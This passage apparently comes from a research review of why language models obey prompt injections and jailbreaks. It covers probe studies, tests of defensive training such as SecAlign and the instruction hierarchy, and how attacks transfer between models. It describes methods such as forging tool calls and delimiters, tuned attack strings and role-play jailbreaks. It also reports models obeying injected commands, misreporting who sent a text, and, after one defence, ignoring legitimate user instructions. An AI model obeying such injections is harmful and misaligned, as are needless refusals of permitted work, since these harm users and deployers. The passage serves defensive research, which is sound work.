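The evidence linking Userness to obedience comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusually vulnerable. Ordinary injections in the researchers' web-page test hijacked it 26% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the other five OpenAI models. The four probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and outsiders can't examine the activations of closed models.

High Userness under a tool tag shows that the text resembles user text along the directions in the activations that the linear probe measures. The model might still record the true tag in a form that the probe misses. The frames around the command may also have affected obedience in ways unrelated to the apparent speaker.

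Edelman and colleagues avoided some of these limits by giving a model a conversation, picking a few words that appeared in it only once, and asking the model whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several real messages into a single message, so the content suggested the wrong sender. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitations of the markers that separate messages.

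Both versions often misled the models, but which one worked better depended on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes because of misleading content but failed on imitated structure, while misleading content was the bigger problem for GPT-5.4. So Ye and colleagues are right that models use cues an attacker can forge, but style is only one of those cues, and models weight them differently. An attack that relies on one cue should work best on models that also rely on it, which may partly explain why some injections carry over between models and others don't.

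Attacks that combined both cues did carry over. Edelman and colleagues tested agents with attacker's tasks drawn from the same pool as the user's, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The tasks were harmless, so the agent only had to recognise whose task it was. It carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

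They also measured how often models followed malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, both when the user sent them and when a tool returned them. Claude Opus 4.8 followed 34.8% from the user and 22.0% from the tool. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%, so the true source made almost no difference. Opus 5's strong resistance in Gray Swan's July benchmark therefore probably didn't come from reliably tracking the source. However, the test let the attacker insert any characters into the tool's output, and many real tools would strip some of them.

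Asking a model who sent a piece of text is a less reliable way to detect injections when the injection also includes text about how to answer. In ordinary cases, asking worked very well for two open-weight models, each of which attributed part of a tool message to the wrong sender only when that part was an injection that had misled it. Edelman and colleagues then added text to the injections about how to answer such questions. The injections still worked, but Gemma 4 31B now misattributed almost none of them and Qwen3.5-27B only 25%. A correct answer about the source is therefore weak evidence that the model acted on the correct source.

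### Information that the model has but does not use

Other experiments suggest that models often represent the difference between an instruction and data, at least when the difference is stated plainly. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models the same command, such as adding 24 and 76, either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. They separately varied whether the command appeared in quotation marks, and reversed how the quotation marks matched the command's role between the probe's training and testing, so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail.

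The probes still distinguished instructions from data well. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random instruction above a random piece of data, was about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

Yu and colleagues then edited the activations to see when this information affects behaviour. They swapped the part of the activations along the instruction–data direction between paired prompts that called for different tools. In Qwen 2.5, swaps in layers 8 to 16 never changed the chosen tool, but swaps in layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82% to 98% of cases. The model could apparently represent a command's role before that representation had much influence on the next action.

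That interpretation has a problem, because both prompts in each pair were real user requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic, so they had the same role. If swapping along the "role" direction still changes which tool the model picks, the direction must carry other information in the later layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap did not compare roles alone. Their more relevant result is that the same direction, without retraining, partly separated 96 hijacked agent runs from 96 in which the agent resisted, with an AUROC of up to 0.84. This fits the results from Ye and colleagues reasonably well.

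*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar gap in Qwen3-4B for attacks that openly tell a customer service model to abandon its role. A probe could detect the attack in early layers, but editing activations before layer 19 hardly affected whether the model complied. The model seems to recognise the attack and obey it.

A probe that detects attacks may only be responding to typical attack wording, so its success on one dataset is weak evidence of what the model itself has recognised. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a probe trained on standard attack data from Qwen3-8B and found that it flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes in applications it had seen. Adding clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data reduced this to 6%.

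The two failures are therefore less separate than the opening table implies, because a network can correctly represent where a text came from while its next action depends on something else. For injections that imitate a user, the evidence better supports misreading, since the probes, the models' answers and the rewording experiments mostly agree. For blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, nobody has done comparable tests on enough models to tell which failure is responsible.

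### Conflicts with nothing harmful in them

A model may also reject an injection because its content looks dangerous. Tests with harmless conflicting instructions avoid this complication. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) put one formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, also swapping the two rules between the messages, and used a program to check most of the criteria for obedience. The models should have followed the system message every time.

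The six models followed a single rule between 75% and 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system's rule conflicted with another rule, the share of answers that followed only the system's rule averaged between 9.6% and 45.8%. Telling the models that they must always follow the system's rule helped some of them, but the best result was 63.8%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts.

| Share of answers that followed the rule | One rule, no conflict | System's rule, in a conflict |
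|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 82–86% | 9.6% |
| Llama 70B | 84–90% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80–84% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 45.8% |

These rules have almost no ambiguity. Qwen 7B and GPT-4o mini followed them almost equally well in isolation, but when the system's and user's rules conflicted, GPT-4o mini put the system's first nearly five times as often. Differences in comprehension can't explain that gap, which most likely comes from training. All six models are from 2024 or earlier generations, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

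The models rarely mentioned the conflict, and when they did, they often still followed the wrong rule. Those cases look more like disobedience than misreading. Geng and colleagues also report that presenting an instruction as the view of an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. They attribute this to social patterns learned in pretraining, which models from different companies would also share.

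Output alone can't show why the model followed the user's rule over the system's in the remaining cases. Ye and colleagues therefore used role probes on gpt-oss-20b to predict, before the model wrote anything, which rule it would follow in 160 of these conflicts. The balance between the probes' "system" and "user" readings predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Misreading therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but far from all.

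They also found that gpt-oss-20b identifies system text largely by its position. A correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens into the input scored about 5% on the "system" reading, well below untagged text at the start. This could explain why long system prompts lose authority. It explains less about the conflicts that Geng and colleagues designed, where the system's rule was already at the beginning.

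In a related test, Zverev and colleagues (2025) measured how well models separate instructions from data in general. Ye and colleagues cite it as evidence that models do this poorly. In their view, though, the test, like other tests of behaviour, doesn't show whether a model mistakes data for instructions or recognises it as data and obeys it anyway.

### Whether a jailbroken model still registers harm

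Early work suggested that most jailbreaks work by hiding the harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) tested 24 kinds of jailbreak on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They used harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them to compute a harmfulness direction, in much the same way as the refusal direction. They then measured how closely each jailbroken prompt aligned with it at the end of the request. Harmful questions without a jailbreak had a similarity of 0.55, and the most effective jailbreaks lowered it substantially.

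There were exceptions, so a weaker harmfulness reading is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. Asking for the answer as an encyclopedia article succeeded 67% of the time, although the reading stayed fairly high. Misspelling the request pushed the reading below zero but worked less than 20% of the time, probably because Vicuna often couldn't understand the request.

The measurement was also weak because the "harmfulness" direction affects refusals just as the refusal direction does. A jailbreak that only suppressed refusal could therefore look as if it had hidden the harm from the model.

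Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell whether a model misreads a harmful request or recognizes the harm and complies anyway. They recorded the model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes template text after the request. At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests clustered together even when the model went on to answer them. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states clustered by whether the model refused.

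Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals by adding a question to the prompt about whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse the request when the question was left out. Some jailbreaks got the model to answer by suppressing the refusal signal, even though the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

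Role-play is the clearest case. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form and put both into four role-play settings. Refusal rates on four open-weight models fell from between 41% and 99% to at most about 10%. To see what happened to the harm signal, let $\mathbf{r}$ be the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the same difference with it. The share of the original signal that survives is

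$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

In successful attacks, 0.75 to 0.80 of the signal remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at the start of the answer. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal, and did so in every case at the best settings, so the activations at the start of the answer influence whether the model refuses.

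Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested that repair on the same requests they had used to calculate it. In a later experiment, edits that countered the scenario's effect also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma, so such edits can make a model refuse indiscriminately. Because a model processes text in order, instructions placed after the request can't affect the reading at the request.

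That last problem fully applies to *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studied an attack that writes the opening of the model's answer for it. The probe measured harmfulness before the attack began, so the attack could not have affected the scores, which were 0.975 for requests the model answered and 0.966 for those it refused. The probe also depended on wording, and its score fell from 0.97 on one standard set of harmful requests to 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently.

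Other kinds of jailbreak do seem to hide the harm at first. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three kinds on Llama 3.1 and found similar patterns on Qwen 2.5. Persona attacks left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, as in the role-play study. Attacks that disguised the request as code suppressed both signals. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still complied. That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every jailbreak works by switching off refusal.

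With all three kinds, signs of harmfulness appeared once the model was writing its answer, though they were weaker for code. So the models could detect in their own output the harm they had either missed in the request or detected without refusing. The code attacks resemble the Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues used, and ambiguity doesn't explain them either. Ambiguity better explains reworded requests, because an attacker who rewrites a request until it looks innocent may have removed the information that a model or a person would need to judge its intent.

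## Changing the training and measuring what remains

Probes and questions can show what a model registers, but not whether different training would change its behavior. To test this, testers train a model further against attacks, then run the same attacks on the original and the retrained model. The language and the architecture stay the same, so a large drop in the attack success rate must come from the training.

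A large drop in successful attacks would support the safeguards explanation, unless the model achieved it by ignoring legitimate instructions as well. Testers therefore also need to measure how much the model's performance on ordinary tasks declines and how well the improvement extends to new kinds of attack.

### Teaching a model which answer to avoid

StruQ, short for structured queries, puts instructions and data in separate slots in the prompt, marked by reserved tokens, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction slot. This resembles a parameterised query in a database, except that nothing enforces the separation once the text is inside the model.

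Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, explain how this training works and what it leaves out. Suppose the instruction is to write a Python function for a described task, and the data ends with an unrelated question about dinosaurs. Let $x$ be this prompt, $y_w$ the correct answer (the function) and $y_l$ the answer the attacker wants (the one about dinosaurs). StruQ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

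which makes the correct answer more likely but doesn't directly discourage the attacker's. For an image classifier with ten labels, raising the probability of one label necessarily lowers the others. A language model has so many possible answers that it can learn to favour $y_w$ while $y_l$ stays nearly as likely as before.

SecAlign uses both answers, through the kind of preference optimisation that Meade and colleagues suspected of making models robust to meaningless strings:

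$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

$p$ is the probability under the model being trained and $p_0$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely, and the attacker's less likely, than under the starting model.

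The training data needs no human labels. The injected question comes from another example in the same public dataset, and that example's answer is used as $y_l$. In 90% of cases, the question directly follows the data. In the rest, a fake answer to the real task comes before the question, as if the model had already finished.

Chen and colleagues tested two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 208 tasks. An attack succeeded if the answer began with a word that the injection demanded. The best handwritten attacks worked more than half the time on the original models and never after SecAlign. The researchers also searched for strings tuned to each model, repeating the search after the defensive training:

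| Success rate of the best tuned strings | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

SecAlign's training data contained no strings of this kind, so the gain extended well beyond the attacks in that data. Scores for general helpfulness didn't fall. These results count against the claim that attacks succeed because language is ambiguous, since the English in the prompts didn't change.

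### A model that ignored its user

The helpfulness test consisted of short, self-contained tasks and missed a serious side effect. A follow-up paper, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), tested larger models and agents and found that the original recipe had nearly destroyed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3's ability to use tools.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
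|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo (agents with tools) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, SEP (instructions inside data) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, tuned strings | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

This happened because the simulated injections had always come at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the developer's instructions come first and the user's request comes last. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty reply.

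The model had gained security by ignoring legitimate instructions, but Chen and colleagues corrected this by moving about half of the simulated injections to the start of the data. In a comparison that changed only this, completed tasks rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0% to 1.9%. Without this correction, the results would have supported the ambiguity explanation. The trained model could complete more tasks than the original, which had failed partly because it often produced no usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. This gain over the original is specific to Llama 3.3. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the recipe cut attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, and completed tasks fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

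The other change was to the answers in the training pairs. The original SecAlign used answers from an old OpenAI model, while Meta-SecAlign used the starting model's own. Attack success on SEP was 4.0% with the model's own answers and 36.2% with answers from GPT-5, even though GPT-5 writes better. Chen and colleagues think that training on unfamiliar answers mostly teaches the model to imitate a new style.

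An attacker with full access to the 70B model's weights could still tune strings that worked nearly half the time. The same training recipe reduced the success of such strings to 20.7% on an 8B Llama, so the larger model remained more vulnerable. Few real attackers have that access to a commercial model, but anyone can download the 70B model. Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection "is not solved".

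### Training against an attacker that adapts

SecAlign prepares its attacks before training begins. Adversarial training in the full sense updates the attack as the model improves:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},\, y)} \left[ \max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) \right]$$

Within a set of allowed changes $C(\hat{x})$ to an original prompt $\hat{x}$, the inner step finds the version $x$ on which the model does worst. The outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that the model does better on $x$. Searching for a tuned string can take more than half an hour per example, so repeating the inner step for millions of updates is impractical.

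OpenAI's solution is to let another language model write the attacks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, apply it to the instruction hierarchy, the ranking that Wallace and colleagues first trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. The ranking now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Let $A_0$ be the set of all possible answers and $S_i$ the answers that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting from the top. Each level narrows the acceptable answers, unless that would leave none:

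$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i \quad \text{(or } A_i = A_{i-1} \text{ when the two sets share no answer)}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, a user can still narrow the choice of answers by asking for French, but asking for the PIN has no effect. Taken literally, this priority rule would also let a web page add any task that doesn't contradict the messages above it, such as forwarding an email. Preventing that requires a stricter rule for text returned by tools.

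Each training task contains a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer. The instructions are easy to follow, such as keeping a password secret or replying only in valid JSON, so that failures come from the conflict between the messages rather than the difficulty of the task. An attacking model without safety training writes a message for the gap, tests it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revises it until the attacker stops or runs out of tries. GPT-5 Mini then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass the check.

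Some of the tasks only look like conflicts. For example, the system message might give a password and say that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model scored slightly higher on robustness (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related questions fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

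Guo and colleagues tested the result on 16 benchmarks, where average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model resisted all the attacks in a fixed internal set of prompt injections against agents, up from 44%. On a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

They also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks as often as they liked. Before the training, attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments, with an average of 33 attempts per assignment. Afterwards, they succeeded in 11.7%, even though they made an average of 52 attempts. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. A program checked the answers, so these figures don't depend on how lenient a judge was.

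The attacks in this test were new, but the tasks were the same 19 types used in training. The test therefore shows that the model learned more than a fixed list of attacks, but not how well it would resist the same people in an unfamiliar setting. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished, frozen GPT-5 Mini, and the attacker's success rate started low but gradually climbed.

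The training modestly reduced the model's performance on some other tests. Scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but the model's win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. On one set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, its score fell from 91% to 90%.

### Successive models from one developer

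Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can compare it with its successor. This test is less controlled because the developer may have changed the pretraining, the size and the filters as well. The clearest case is still from the 2026 competition, where the same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues ran several commercial models on the same tests as Llama. They delivered the injections through a dummy tool so that the models would receive them from a source they should treat as untrusted.

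| Attack success rate | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 20.4% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 0% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP | 37.4% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 74.6% |

Google and OpenAI both nearly eliminated the problem on AgentDojo, where an injection tries to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Google made almost no progress on SEP, where an instruction sits inside text that the model should only process, and OpenAI's newer model did worse. If GPT-5 had learned that it shouldn't obey text from a tool, it should have resisted both. More likely, its training covered agents and harmful actions much better than stray instructions in a document. OpenAI may reasonably care less about stray instructions, and the models may also have had outside filters that catch only dangerous ones.

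Attack success rates in the competition were similarly uneven. Dziemian and colleagues report 4.8% for agents using general tools, 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% for coding agents. They suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. That fits the safeguards explanation, though the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack for other reasons.

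Anthropic's models show the same unevenness. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but did worse against the automated attacker. A developer can make a model much more resistant to one set of attacks without improving it as much against another.

Meta also entered a 70B SecAlign model in the competition, and participants attacked it in the 29 main scenarios that didn't need image support. Dziemian and colleagues later reran a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine per scenario from each model. The collection included 217 attacks from the SecAlign model, 253 from DeepSeek V3.1 and 211 from Kimi K2, the last two being other open-weight models without image support. By this rough measure, the SecAlign model was about as easy to break as two models without SecAlign training, despite its special training against injections. More generally, defences that kept attack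 success rates near zero on fixed benchmarks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt.

The training may still have helped, because the original Llama 3.3 wasn't included and might have done far worse. A fair test would expose both versions to the same attackers, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5 Mini.

### What the models learn from the training

Such failures might occur partly because training teaches a model to recognise attacks but not to tell who is speaking. Ye and colleagues, whose example of the secrets file illustrated the difference, argue this most forcefully.

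Memorisation fails on new attacks, and they argue that it also leaves the model unable to limit its distrust to the right source. A model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files will distrust them from its user too. If it learns to distrust text that resembles reasoning, because attackers forge such text, it may start to distrust its own reasoning. Its written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what it does next.

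In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built to follow Wallace and colleagues' recipe, then gave it system prompts with a restriction, such as not recommending specific investments, and requests for what the restriction ruled out. A sentence telling the model to disregard the restriction appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt.

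| Share of requests refused | Override in user's message | Override in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Before the training, GPT-3.5 gave the override some weight when it came from the system prompt. Afterwards, it refused regardless of the source. The training apparently taught it to react to the override's wording rather than the sender's rank, and an instruction hierarchy is meant to do the opposite. The evidence covers only 50 prompts and an old model, and OpenAI's own version may have behaved differently. It is also debatable what a model should do when a system prompt contradicts itself.

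In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by training the 8B Llama 3 on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The right answer is "Hypothetical". Because the training contained no attacks, the model couldn't succeed in later tests by recognising attacks it had already seen.

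After the training, the model resisted 90% of one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 10%, and 33% of a harder set, up from 4%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain tasks, such as checking grammar, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training raised resistance on the harder set from 33% to 96%.

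This exposed another shortcut the model had learned, which was to follow whatever text came closest to the beginning of the prompt. When a few bland sentences about being a helpful assistant came before the main instruction, the model often followed the user's text instead. On a simple password check, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position had a similar effect. This matches the finding by Ye and colleagues that gpt-oss-20b identifies system text largely by its position.

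Wang and colleagues think developers who patch such shortcuts one at a time will keep finding new ones. They may be right, but each patch made the model much more robust, as the safeguards explanation predicts.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign by giving them two harmless exam questions at once. They counted a refusal whenever they couldn't find an answer in the output. On general-knowledge questions, the Llama 3 version of StruQ failed to answer the second question 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the original model.

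That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Llama prompt put the second question in the data slot, where StruQ trains models to ignore questions. The Mistral prompt is a better test because it put both questions in a single instruction. On that prompt, failures on the second question rose from 2.3% with the original model to 62.2% with StruQ and 89.6% with SecAlign, while the models still answered nearly all the first questions. But SecAlign's format for Mistral separates instructions from data with only a space. If Li and colleagues tested models trained in that format, position was almost the only cue the models could have learned for telling the two apart.

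They also report that trigger words common in attacks raise false alarms by up to 50%. The largest increases were in separate filters rather than retrained models. When models had to classify harmless prompts as injections or not, SecAlign's false alarms rose from 0% to 15.9% on Llama but didn't rise on Mistral. The prompts with trigger words were a different set from those without, so removing the words from the same prompts is a more informative test. Doing so lowered one filter's false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8%, but another's only from 58.5% to 47.7%. Some defences clearly react to trigger words, but not all do, and the words rarely explain the whole effect.

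### Marking data inside the model

If models rely on shortcuts because the role tags are too weak a signal, developers could strengthen that signal. Wang and colleagues did this by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, where $d$ is 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, but each user token's position now also reflects its source.

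With the original training data, the gap raised Llama 3's resistance on the harder extraction set from 33% to 62%, and Gemma 2's from 70% to 92%. It helped less against attempts to hijack the model's task, where Llama 3 improved only from 33% to 37%. It also slightly lowered resistance on the easier extraction set. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 96% to 98% with or without the gap. Training the model's delimiter tokens more intensively, the obvious remedy for weak tags, made almost no difference.

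Other designs change the vectors themselves. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* adopts one called instructional segment embeddings, and describes another, by Zverev and colleagues, known as ASIDE. If $\mathbf{e}(w)$ is the usual vector for the word $w$, the two designs replace it with

$$\mathbf{e}(w) + \mathbf{s}_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad R\,\mathbf{e}(w)$$

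respectively. In segment embeddings, $\mathbf{s}_k$ is a learned vector for level $k$ of the hierarchy, which the model adds to every token at that level. In ASIDE, $R$ is a fixed rotation that applies only to data. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the words in a document keep their relations to one another, but the whole document points in a different direction from the instructions.

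Pant and colleagues assumed in their argument that a word becomes the same vector whoever wrote it, which isn't true in either design. An attacker can imitate a user's style but can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it after the attacker has finished writing. Both designs give the model better evidence, but they don't enforce a boundary, because the model still has to learn what the mark means and later layers can still mix the two kinds of text.

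### The developers' reply

The best evidence that GPT-5 Mini did more than memorise known attacks is that its gains extended well beyond the tasks it was trained on. Guo and colleagues trained it only on tasks that a program can grade, which excluded jailbreaks. Yet when they put a safety policy in the system prompt, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of helpfulness. Their tests for needless refusal also show that the model didn't just learn to refuse whenever a password came up.

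Meta-SecAlign provides similar evidence. Its training data had injections only at the start or end, but the 70B model also ignored injections in the middle of news articles, where the attack success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. When asked to reword a command without carrying it out, the model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. A model that only avoided commands would have done badly on this task.

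These results rule out the crudest forms of memorisation, but they don't establish that the models track the source of the text. The attacks that carried over best in the 2026 competition suggest that many models don't. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the three most successful strategies in the reruns all imitated the structure of a conversation, by forging tool calls, delimiters, or messages from the user and the model. Each worked about 30% of the time. Their margin over other strategies was small, and most of the attacks came from weaker models, but we would expect this pattern if training has dealt with familiar commands better than with text that fakes its source.

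A swap test on the same model before and after training would largely settle whether the model has learned to tell who is speaking or to avoid a kind of content. The tester puts identical instructions in the user's message and in a tool's output. If the model has learned to tell who is speaking, it will obey fewer of the tool's instructions after training but just as many of the user's harmless ones. If it obeys fewer from both, it has learned to avoid a kind of content. Ye and colleagues suggest adding role probes to see whether training changes how the model represents the speaker. They probed only finished models, so their results don't show what any particular training changed.

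Settling the wider dispute would take a longer experiment, with several rounds of training and new attackers in each. The missing-boundary version of the ambiguity explanation would gain support if the attack success rate stopped falling at some level, or fell further only as the model began to follow its users' instructions less. The safeguards explanation would gain support if the rate kept falling while the model remained as useful. The single round on GPT-5 Mini looks more like the second outcome, since the rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7% with only a small loss of usefulness.

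For commercial models, the closest thing to a swap test is the comparison by Edelman and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 followed malicious instructions more often when they came from the user than when they came from a tool. This gap disappeared in Opus 5, which followed fewer malicious instructions from the user and more from the tool.

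## Checking whether the models share internal representations

Retraining can show how much of a model's weakness comes from its training, but not why another company's model has the same weakness. According to the shared-representation explanation, the same text breaks both models because they encode it in similar ways. If so, attacks should transfer better between models with more similar encodings, and making two models more alike should increase transfer between them. Angell and colleagues tested both predictions.

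### Measuring how alike two models are

Activations are hard to compare directly. One model may use 2,048 numbers for each token and another 5,120, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one model has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. They then linked every prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours, the prompts with the closest activations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links for models A and B, the similarity of the two models is

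$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

which is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

As a small example, take four prompts that ask for a poem, a song, a recipe and a menu, and link each to its nearest neighbour. Model A links the poem and the song to each other, and the recipe and the menu to each other. Model B has the same links except that it links the recipe to the poem. The two models have five different links between them and share three, so their similarity is 0.6. In the real test, two models with unrelated encodings would score about 0.005.

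The prompts were harmless so that the score wouldn't simply reflect two models refusing the same requests.

The measure comes from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models with different data and training goals are converging on a common way of representing the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making models deeper or wider can artificially raise similarity scores. After a correction that compared each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall shape of the encodings, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Angell and colleagues therefore used the more reliable kind of measure, though without the correction. They also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look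 somewhat stronger than it is.

### Similarity and transfer in 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and used StrongREJECT to score ten answers from each model to each prompt. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of source and target models, they measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. An attack succeeded if at least one of the target's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

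The AUROC reported for the prediction is the chance that an attack that broke the target had been stronger on the source than an attack that didn't. It depends on how the attacks rank, not on how many succeed, so it avoids much of the problem with one-way transfer from robust models to weak ones. But it will be above 0.5 even for models with nothing particular in common if some jailbreaks are generally better than others.

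No pair of very similar models had poor transfer. Many dissimilar pairs also had good transfer, so similarity was not the only factor. In a recorded talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar to each other, perhaps because they shared training data or because one had learned from another's output.

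The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, and three were 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The researchers averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, so the six models provide only 15 data points.

The version of the paper published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. That may be right, but a cipher can also fail because the target can't read it, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64. In the talk, Angell described a model that misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave a useless answer. Several of the 20 models were very small,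 so such misunderstandings were probably common.

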